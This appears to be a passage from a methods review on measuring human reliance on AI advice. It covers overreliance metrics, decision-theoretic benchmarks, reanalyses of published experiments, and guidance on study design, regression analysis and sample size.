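The usual measure of overreliance counts every wrong prediction that people accept as a mistake. But people have to decide before they know whether a prediction is right, and even the best available policy may mean accepting some wrong ones. In the running example, people are right on 65 of 100 cases unaided and the model is right on 70. Suppose that when they disagree, nothing about the case shows who is right. People then do best to adopt the model's answer every time, which makes them right on 70 cases. They also accept all 30 of its errors, so their overreliance score is 100%. People who see Explanation A accept 24 of the errors, a score of 80%, but they get 68 cases right.

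### Judging the outcome or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge reliance. Under outcome grading, people rely appropriately if they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Under strategy grading, they rely appropriately if they accept advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

Fok and Weld object that outcome grading depends on luck. By that standard, a patient who chose the best doctor in the world but had a bad result chose wrongly. Identical decisions can also get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information, and the AI predicts that both applicants will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who accepted both predictions counts as right to rely on the AI for the first applicant and wrong to rely on it for the second.

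They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If there are two options and the errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree is

$$\frac{0.99999 \times 0.4}{0.99999 \times 0.4 + 0.00001 \times 0.6} \approx 0.999985$$

The person is right in only about one disagreement in 67,000. Without a way to recognise those cases, the person should always follow the AI, and will then accept every error it makes.

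Under the same assumptions, people should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less likely than the AI to be right on that case. So someone who is less accurate than the AI overall may still do well to keep an answer they are unusually sure of.

How we grade people's strategies depends on what information we expect them to use. Someone who knows only the track records will always follow the same source, so they can't be more accurate than the better one. Someone who also looks at the case may do better, like a photographer who knows that a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but goes wrong in snow. People can also use the advice itself. For example, if an AI rarely gives false positives, they can accept its positive results and examine the negative ones more carefully. More decisions will count as mistakes if we expect people to use more of this information.

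Researchers still need outcomes, because they have no other way to learn when the AI does better than people. Luck also tends to average out over many cases, so people who accept right advice much more often than wrong advice can probably tell the two apart to some extent. But outcomes do not show that people could have avoided every error. If one in ten applicants who look equally reliable defaults, even the best loan officer will sometimes accept a prediction of repayment that turns out to be wrong.

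Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that researchers have not agreed on how often people should accept advice. Some standards conflict with following the better source. For example, the standard Schoeffer and colleagues used treats reliance as excessive when people accept advice more often than it is right.

### How often people switch and when they switch

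Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make strategy grading precise by comparing people with an ideal reasoner. The reasoner sees the case, the person's unaided answer and the AI's answer, and knows how all three relate to the truth. The reasoner then has to choose one of the two answers. The comparison uses four quantities:

1. The **reliance level** is another name for the switch fraction, which is 60% for Explanation A.
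2. The **rational baseline** is the better of two scores, one from always using the person's answer and one from always using the AI's. In the running example it is 70%.
3. The **rational benchmark** is the score the ideal reasoner expects when choosing case by case. The reasoner's own reliance level is the appropriate one, so people who switch more often over-rely and people who switch less often under-rely.
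4. The **benchmark at a fixed reliance level** is the ideal reasoner's score when forced to switch as often as the people in the study did, but free to choose the best cases for it.

These quantities divide the gap between people and the ideal reasoner into two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \text{rational benchmark} - \text{benchmark at people's reliance level}$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \text{benchmark at people's reliance level} - \text{people's score}$$

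Guo, Wu and colleagues express both losses as shares of the gap between the rational baseline and the rational benchmark, but accuracy points are easier to follow.

For Explanation A, the result depends on how much the cases reveal:

| What the cases reveal about disagreements | Best reliance level | Rational benchmark | Benchmark at 60% reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
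| Nothing | 100% | 70% | 68% | 2 points | 0 points |
| Something (length of review) | 57% | 77% | 76.5% | 0.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Everything | 57% | 85% | 84% | 1 point | 16 points |

If people can't tell from the cases whether the advice is right, their best policy is to always switch, so a reliance level of 60% is too low. People who switch that often can expect to score at most 68%, two points lower than if they always switched.

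If the ideal reasoner can tell from each case who is right, it switches in the 20 disagreements where the model is right and keeps the person's answer in the other 15. A reliance level of 60% requires 21 switches, so at least one must be wrong. Explanation A's reliance level is therefore nearly right, and of the 17 points people lose, 16 come from switching in the wrong cases.

The middle row shows a hypothetical case in which 20 of the disagreements are on long reviews, where the model is right 16 times, and 15 are on short reviews, where it is right four times. A reasoner who can use only length switches to the model's prediction on all the long reviews and none of the short ones. This means accepting four wrong predictions and rejecting four right ones. Judged by outcome, these are eight mistakes, but the reasoner could not have chosen better using length alone.

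The framework helps explain a contradiction that Guo, Wu and colleagues see in earlier research. When people with AI assistance do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the AI too rarely. Yet researchers who look at individual decisions often report that people accepted too much wrong advice. Explanation A fits both descriptions, since people reach 68% accuracy, between the 65% of people alone and the 70% of the AI alone, and accept 80% of the wrong predictions. Whether they should have switched more often depends on what they could learn from the cases.

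Discrimination loss depends on how often people switch as well as on how well they tell good advice from bad. Suppose that the cases contain enough information to show whether the advice is right. People who always switch then have no discrimination loss, even if they can't tell good advice from bad, because nobody could do better at that reliance level. People who saw only the predictions switched in 40% of disagreements, and they lose 6 points to reliance and 12 to discrimination. The discrimination loss rises to 16 points for people who saw Explanation A, but neither group showed any discernment when switching.

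People who saw Explanation B also switched in 60% of disagreements, and they got 76% right. If the explanation came only from the case and the model, the ideal reasoner could have done at least as well without it. Unless the result was luck, poor discrimination therefore accounts for at least 8 of the points that people lost under Explanation A.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, people did worse than the rational baseline with almost every kind of assistance, so they would have done better by always following the model. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline because people were right and the AI wrong on only about one review in 15, judging by the averages that Berger and colleagues report for this task. Guo, Wu and colleagues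 conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity, because even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from people's answers.

They also compared people who saw highlighted words with people who learned how accurate the model was. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was lower in the group that knew the accuracy. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the model was likely to do better than them. It is not obvious how, since the figure was the same for every review.

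The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, had attributed the failure of explanations partly to overreliance. The reanalysis covers only its law school admission questions. People did better than the rational baseline, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. They switched more often than the ideal reasoner would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, as under Explanation A when the cases reveal everything. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that explanations for such tasks should help people recognise individual errors, rather than adjust their general trust in the AI.

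In the third experiment, published in 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore have brought their reliance closer to the best level without helping them judge which predictions to accept. But this comparison is less certain because the people who saw the prediction immediately gave no unaided answers, so any used in the reanalysis had to come from elsewhere.

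The participants gave both a yes-or-no answer and a probability of re-arrest. Guo, Wu and colleagues conclude that people were better at the probability task because they scored higher on it, but the scoring rule makes this comparison misleading. Each answer scored one minus the squared difference between the answer and the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. Answering 50% for every defendant therefore scores 0.75, while choosing "yes" or "no" by coin toss scores 0.5 on average. Comparisons within each task are better evidence. People with the AI's help estimated probabilities better than unaided people, but did about the same on yes-or-no answers.

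### How much could an explanation have helped?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply the same approach to explanations. They calculate how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the information in a case, how much of that gain people miss when they decide without the explanation, and how much the explanation actually improves their decisions.

On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, people's decisions without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Showing people similar examples raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, slightly less than highlighting words did. On Bansal and colleagues' reviews of beer and books, most explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions lacked. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that their method could have predicted before the study that these explanations would not help.

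Improved accuracy still doesn't show that people used the information in an explanation, since even randomly highlighted words raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by 7 points.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also disagree with Fok and Weld about what makes an explanation useful. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people outperform the AI only if they make its answer easier to verify. In their table of 29 experimental comparisons, people working with the AI did better than either alone in all five where the explanations allowed verification. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can also help by making people rely more on their own knowledge. In the running example, a note that the model often errs on short reviews could help people reach 77% accuracy, even though it would not let them verify any single prediction.

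### What the benchmark takes for granted

Researchers cannot observe the ideal reasoner, so they have to estimate how well it would do. This is difficult when every case is different, because a single review doesn't show how often the model is right on reviews like it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat each outcome in the data as if the reasoner could have predicted it from the case. In the running example, this always gives 85%. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and assume the reasoner knows only how often each source is right within each group. They keep the groups large enough for the results to hold on data they have set aside. Grouping the reviews by length, for example, gives 77%.

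The main results of the three reanalyses use the upper bound, though Guo, Wu and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with grouped cases. The upper bound has much of the same problem as outcome grading, because it counts people's failures to predict outcomes as errors even when those outcomes may have been unpredictable. This problem matters more for re-arrests, which depend partly on chance, than for questions with a definite answer.

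The framework also requires people's unaided answers, and collecting them may change how people respond to advice. It does not suit numerical estimates, because its ideal reasoner must choose either the person's answer or the AI's, while people often settle on a value in between.

Researchers also may not know what people were trying to achieve. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if they had enough information to work out the best decision, including how they would be scored. The three researchers examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 had tasks that could be scored. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

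This is a demanding standard, since participants also know things that the experimenter didn't tell them. Hullman and colleagues reply that a study that depends on such knowledge is partly testing whether participants' beliefs match the researcher's data. They accept that a study without this information can still show that an explanation changed people's accuracy.

Even clear instructions may not determine what people want. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 online workers to categorise images with an AI's help. Who got more work depended partly on an evaluator's ratings, and the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to consider only expected accuracy. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when the evaluator could see how often they switched, and in 30.5% when the evaluator could not. They were also less accurate when the evaluator could see this,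 at 76.4% instead of 79.1%.

These workers would have been more accurate if they had switched more often. But they also wanted to look confident in their own judgement, and they had some reason to, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, the raters penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. Even so, the workers may have been too reluctant to switch, since the averages suggest that three extra switches would have produced nearly two more right answers.

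### When the model is far more accurate than its users

People need a good reason to reject advice from a model that is much more accurate than they are. On the hotel reviews, the averages from Berger and colleagues imply that the AI was right in about 87% of disagreements.

People often fail to make full use of such a model. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much of a task's useful information is contained in different decisions. In one experiment, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of it, while people's decisions contained about 15% without the AI's help and only about 30% with it.

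Fok and Weld ask whether an AI that is much better than people should decide alone, since people who trust it blindly provide no real oversight. That would be reasonable if accuracy were the only concern and the AI's advantage were sure to last. But the policy that worked best on past cases can become a bad one when the cases change, and people who accept all of the AI's advice are unlikely to notice.

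*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of advice as the value of the new information it provides minus the harm from using it badly. In its mathematical model, people wrongly treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence. For example, a doctor and an AI may reach the same diagnosis from the same X-ray, and the doctor may take their agreement as a second piece of evidence. A weak AI that shares much of a person's evidence can then make that person's decisions worse. If AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, letting it decide alone eventually becomes the best option. This result is theoretical, and how far it applies in practice depends on whether people do learn.

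Berger and colleagues propose a way to keep people involved without asking them to judge advice. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The published averages imply that the second person was right in about 62% of disagreements, no more often than the AI. On the hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance, the method did worse than advice with an explanation in three comparisons.

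### When one error is worse than another

Unequal costs can make it sensible to reject advice that is probably right. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the standard rule for a choice between acting and holding back. The best choice is to act when the probability that action is needed is at least

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

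If missing a disease is three times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat when the chance of disease is at least 25%. If missing it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%.

In an example from Amin and colleagues, one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. The chance that a patient has the disease is 83% if both flag the patient and about 2% if only one does.

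With a threshold of 25%, the doctor should treat only when both the doctor and the AI have flagged the patient. The doctor should follow the AI when it says a flagged patient is healthy, but ignore it when it flags a patient the doctor thought was healthy. With a threshold of 1%, a flag from either is enough, so the doctor should do the opposite. After flagging a patient, the doctor should now reject the AI's "healthy", even though it is right about 98% of the time in such cases.

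In a diagnosis example in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), where a missed disease is three times as bad as a false alarm, experts become less willing to give up a positive diagnosis on the AI's advice and more willing to give up a negative one. A single reliance level hides this difference. The framework of Guo, Wu and colleagues can account for it by scoring decisions by how bad their errors are instead of by accuracy. But its ideal reasoner must accept any answer on which the person and the AI agree. If both think a patient is probably healthy but there is still a 30% chance of disease, a doctor who treats whenever the chance is above 25% should treat anyway.

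A recommendation may already include a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. In the Dane County trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the tool combined its risk scores with other information, including how much risk the jurisdiction was willing to tolerate. When judges saw the recommendation, they released 162 people for whom the tool advised cash bail, and required bail from only 70 whom it advised releasing. Some of these judges may have agreed with the tool about the risk but considered needless bail a worse error than the tool's designers did. Scoring needless bail and mistaken release equally would treat this difference in values as poor judgement of the advice.

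## How should a study that reports agreement be designed and analysed?

The right design depends on what the researchers want to claim. Most studies of explanations aim at one of the three claims below, and an overall agreement rate can support only the first.

| Claim | Comparison | Correct answers | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation makes people follow advice more | The same predictions without the explanation | Not needed | Higher agreement rate or switch fraction |
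| It helps people recognise errors | The same | Needed, with plenty of wrong predictions | Acceptance of right advice rises relative to acceptance of wrong advice |
| It improves decisions | The same, plus people without the model and the model alone | Needed, with errors about as common as in practice | Higher accuracy, or less harmful errors |

The second and third claims pull the choice of cases in different directions, because a model worth using makes few errors.

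### Choosing the cases

People need a reason to consult the model. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues assessed 53 datasets from research on explaining language-processing models and judged only 17 suitable for studying reliance. Many of the others had no real application or were too easy. People can tell whether a 15-word laptop review is positive without help, so matching the model's answer there doesn't show that they relied on it.

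Many researchers show participants far more errors than the model normally makes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave each participant eight difficult science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, four right and four wrong. They argue that if the model were nearly always right, people who trusted every answer would rarely go wrong, and every type of explanation would look good. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, which made the groups easy to compare. They drew the other four at random from a larger set so that the results would depend less on a few hand-picked problems.

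Frequent errors can change how people treat a model, though. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants saw which attempts had failed, so the effect is probably weaker in studies without feedback. Even so, an experiment in which half the predictions are wrong may underestimate how readily people would follow the same model at work.

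Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, then weighting the two rates by the model's normal accuracy. The correction assumes that people would accept each kind of advice at the same rate if errors were rarer, and the bids give some reason to doubt that. Researchers could test this by running a second group with a realistic error rate.

A model's errors can also fall mostly on one answer. Suppose that a model's wrong predictions about hotel reviews are all "genuine", while its right predictions are evenly split between "genuine" and "deceptive". An explanation that merely makes people more suspicious of reviews will lead them to reject more of the errors without reducing their overall acceptance of right predictions, so they will seem better at spotting errors. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*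 (2026) addresses this problem in an experiment on recognising AI-written text. Some explanations seemed to favour the answer "human" in a pilot study, so the analysis lets each explanation's effect differ between human-written and AI-written texts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* avoids the problem by design. Its 64 car listings were half fairly priced and half overpriced, and the AI was right on three-quarters of each.

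The mix of answers made a large difference in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). Its 46 participants diagnosed invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with a model's advice. Each participant worked with two models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on about 90% dengue cases. The researchers showed 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each, so both models appeared to be right half the time. When people were wrong and the advice was right, they switched 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the unbalanced one. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answers 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one.

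Von Felten and colleagues conclude that unbalanced training data makes it harder for people to rely on a model appropriately. The choice of cases may explain part of the result. The study used different patients for each model, and the unbalanced model's set over-represented dengue, although the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants who doubted a diagnosis of dengue were using the information they had, but they lost marks whenever the model was right. A report of such a study should therefore give the error rate, how often each answer was correct, and how often the model gave each answer.

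### The order of errors and the length of the session

Agreement can rise during an experiment even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to identify occupations from 50 short biographies. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong model prediction. Among people who saw no explanations, agreement rose by about 11 percentage points over the 50 tasks. Acceptance of wrong predictions generally rose too, by about 13 points, and people spent less and less time on each task.

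Fatigue could explain this, but so could growing trust in the model. To find out which, the researchers had some participants complete the blocks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Overreliance was no lower with short sessions, but the comparison was inconclusive because the participants found so many sessions annoying and there were only 47 people in four groups. Until someone resolves this, readers should be careful about comparing agreement in a study of 50 tasks with agreement in a study of ten.

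When the model makes its errors seems to matter less. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues showed people 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that a model had supposedly drawn around a face. Participants could confirm the box or move it. The model was right on 60% of images for everyone, but its errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the group. Agreement was measured as the overlap between a participant's final box and the model's. Order made a difference mainly on difficult images with a misplaced box, where the overlap averaged 19% if most errors came early and 24% otherwise. A survey of earlier work, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), describes a stronger effect in another experiment, where people who saw a system's strengths first later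 made significantly more mistakes.

Researchers can guard against both problems by spreading errors evenly through the session, shuffling the cases separately for each participant, and including the trial number in the analysis.

### Control groups

A group that never sees the model provides the baseline for both agreement and overreliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment with tutors and online workers, people who saw no AI suggestions also made mistakes on the questions the AI got wrong, though significantly fewer than people who saw the suggestions.

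Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend showing the group without explanations the model's confidence as well as its prediction. Confidence is easy to display, so an explanation is hard to justify if it helps no more than the confidence score does.

Another control is an explanation with no useful content, such as the random shading that Lai and Tan used. If it raises agreement as much as a real explanation does, the content of the real one probably isn't responsible for the increase. For written explanations, researchers could use a text of similar length and tone that only restates the answer.

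### Payment and instructions

Participants need enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. In a simplified version, participants know that the model is 80% accurate and that each wrong decision costs them 50 cents, but not how common delays are. Those who see explanations follow more wrong predictions, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

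The participants could not have worked out the best decision, because it depends on how often flights are delayed. If the model is right on 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and half of all flights are delayed, a prediction of delay has an 80% chance of being right. If only one flight in ten is delayed, the chance is 31%. The experimenters therefore cannot conclude that the participants decided badly.

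Hullman and colleagues also recommend paying participants by the same rule that the analysis uses to score them. Only seven of the 39 experiments they assessed did this throughout, and 14 paid a flat fee. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies that used online workers. Of these, 52 mention a bonus, and most give no reason for the amount they paid.

A bonus can change how much people rely on the model. Most schemes reward a correct final answer however the participant reached it, so when a model is much more accurate than its users, the easiest way to earn the bonus is to copy the model. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tests schemes that also reward independent effort. One pays £0.06 for that effort, but only on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Agreement rates from studies that pay in such different ways are not comparable.

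The accuracy stated in the instructions should also match the model's accuracy on the cases participants see. Hullman and colleagues often found that participants had learned the model's accuracy on one set of data and then worked on cases where its accuracy was different. Adding extra errors causes this mismatch unless the instructions give the accuracy for the cases used in the study. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) avoids it by using a selection of images on which the accuracy was 85%, the same as the stated accuracy and the accuracy on the full dataset.

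### Testing whether people became more discerning

If 240 people each judge 16 cases, the study has 3,840 decisions, but these are not independent, because some people accept advice more readily than others and some cases are hard for everyone. An analysis that ignores this can make a result look more certain than it is. Many recent experiments, including *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), therefore use mixed-effects regression, which includes a separate adjustment for each person and each case.

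Let *p<sub>ij</sub>* be the probability that person *i* accepts the advice on case *j*. *E<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the person sees explanations and 0 if not, and *R<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_i + \beta_2 R_j + \beta_3 E_i R_j + u_i + v_j$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of accepting the advice. On the right:

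- *β*<sub>0</sub> gives the log-odds of accepting wrong advice without an explanation, for a typical person and case.
- *β*<sub>1</sub> is the effect of the explanation when the advice is wrong.
- *β*<sub>2</sub> is the difference between right and wrong advice when there is no explanation.
- *β*<sub>3</sub>, the interaction, is the extra effect of the explanation when the advice is right. A positive value means that the explanation made people more discerning.
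- *u<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are the adjustments for the person and the case.

In the running example, people who see only the predictions switch in 40% of disagreements, whether the model is right or wrong. Applied to the disagreements, and leaving out the adjustments, the formula gives these values:

| | Switch when model right | Switch when model wrong | *β*<sub>1</sub> | *β*<sub>3</sub> |
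|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 60% | 60% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Explanation B | 80% | 33% | −0.29 | 2.08 |

Explanation A multiplies the odds of switching by 2.25 whether the model is right or wrong, so the interaction is zero. Explanation B multiplies the odds by 6 when the model is right and by 0.75 when it is wrong. The ratio of 6 to 0.75 is 8, which equals *e* raised to the power *β*<sub>3</sub>. Researchers who don't have unaided answers can fit the same regression to all final answers, but the ratio for Explanation B then falls to about 4, because most of those answers matched the prediction from the start.

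To show discernment, a study needs to test the interaction between the condition and whether the AI was right. A large effect on switching is not enough. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of how people classify news articles with an AI's help, the odds of switching were 3.2 times as high in the "detailed" condition as in the "brief" one. That result alone supports a claim about willingness to follow the AI, not about discernment.

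Testing right and wrong advice separately does not replace testing the interaction between explanation and advice correctness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations significantly increased acceptance of right advice (p = 0.007) but not of wrong advice (p = 0.515), yet the interaction was not significant (p = 0.39).

Researchers should report percentages alongside the interaction, because odds can be misleading near 100%. If an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 90% to 95% and of wrong advice from 50% to 68%, it multiplies the odds by about 2.1 in both cases. The interaction is close to zero, although acceptance rises by 18 percentage points for wrong advice and only 5 for right advice.

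Comparing the rates can also change how we interpret a published result. Palod and colleagues conclude that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they were given arguments both for and against the model's answer. The rates of accepting wrong answers below are calculated from their published figures for accuracy and for acceptance of right answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
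|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before it answers, increased the difference just as much, but people who saw it were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Each group made fewer than 100 judgements each of right and wrong answers. The 13-point improvement therefore has a standard error of about 10 points, so the experiment does not firmly establish an improvement for either type of explanation.

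### How many people and how many cases?

The running example has 20 disagreements with right advice and 15 with wrong advice per 100 cases. In a 20-case session, each person therefore has about four of the first kind and three of the second. One decision changes a person's score by about 25 percentage points on the first kind and 33 on the second, so researchers need many participants to detect a modest effect.

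Suppose an explanation raises switching to right advice from 40% to 50% and leaves switching to wrong advice at 40%. The interaction is then 10 percentage points. If decisions are independent, the variance of one person's difference between the two switching rates is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{4} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{3} = 0.1400$$

without the explanation, and

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{4} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{3} = 0.1425$$

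with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.1400 + 0.1425)}{0.10^2} \approx 222$$

people. To detect a 10-point rise in switching overall, each group would need only about 55. A study large enough to show that people follow advice more can thus be far too small to show whether they have become more discerning.

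The same calculation shows when it is worth adding errors:

| Wrong predictions among 20 cases | Disagreements with right advice | Disagreements with wrong advice | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 1 | 452 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 222 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5 | 210 |

With six errors instead of two, the study needs half as many people. Going from six to ten saves only 12 more people per group, which doesn't justify making the model look much worse than it is.

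More people cannot make up for too few cases. Suppose the explanation's effect on switching varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and everyone sees the same 14 right and 6 wrong predictions. If researchers want to generalise to other cases, the standard error of the interaction cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{14} + \frac{0.2^2}{6}} \approx 0.10$$

or 10 points, however many people take part. They could not reliably detect a 10-point effect. Drawing each person's cases from a pool of 200 would reduce this minimum to about 3 points. The regression accounts for such variation only if it also lets the effect of the explanation differ between cases, which the formula above does not.

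How much people and cases differ depends on the experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the chance of a correct decision varied widely between cars but hardly at all between people. *The explanation makes sense* found no measurable variation between articles, though it had only about six decisions per article. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, the analysis had to adjust for both people and images. It is safer to plan for differences between both people and cases from the start.

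The simple formula leaves out much of this variation, so researchers increasingly estimate sample sizes by simulating the whole experiment. Pesenti and colleagues used simulation to calculate that 330 people judging 40 images each would give them an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium interaction. Hullman and colleagues suggest also simulating an ideal decision-maker before recruiting anyone, to check that the information in the explanation could improve decisions by a detectable amount.

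### What to report

The table below lists what readers need to interpret an agreement rate, with the effect of explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* as the example. The figures combine people who saw the AI's separate assessments of photographs and specifications with people who did not. The agreement rates, the accuracy figures and the range for the interaction are calculated from the published results.

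| Item | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 120 | 120 |
| Cases | 64 cars, 16 with wrong advice; 16 cars per person | The same |
| Payment and feedback | Flat fee, no feedback | The same |
| Unaided agreement | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agreement rate | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy (AI alone: 75%) | 62.4% | 65.4% |
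| Interaction, as a ratio of odds | – | 1.15 (95% interval about 0.8 to 1.6) |

Explanations made people follow the advice more, but without unaided answers nobody can tell how much of the 67.4% agreement the advice caused. Decisions improved by three percentage points, a significant gain by the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025). The interaction gives no good evidence that explanations made people more discerning. Its interval excludes an effect as large as Explanation B's, which would be about 4 on this scale, but includes a modest improvement that 240 people judging 16 cars each were too few to detect.
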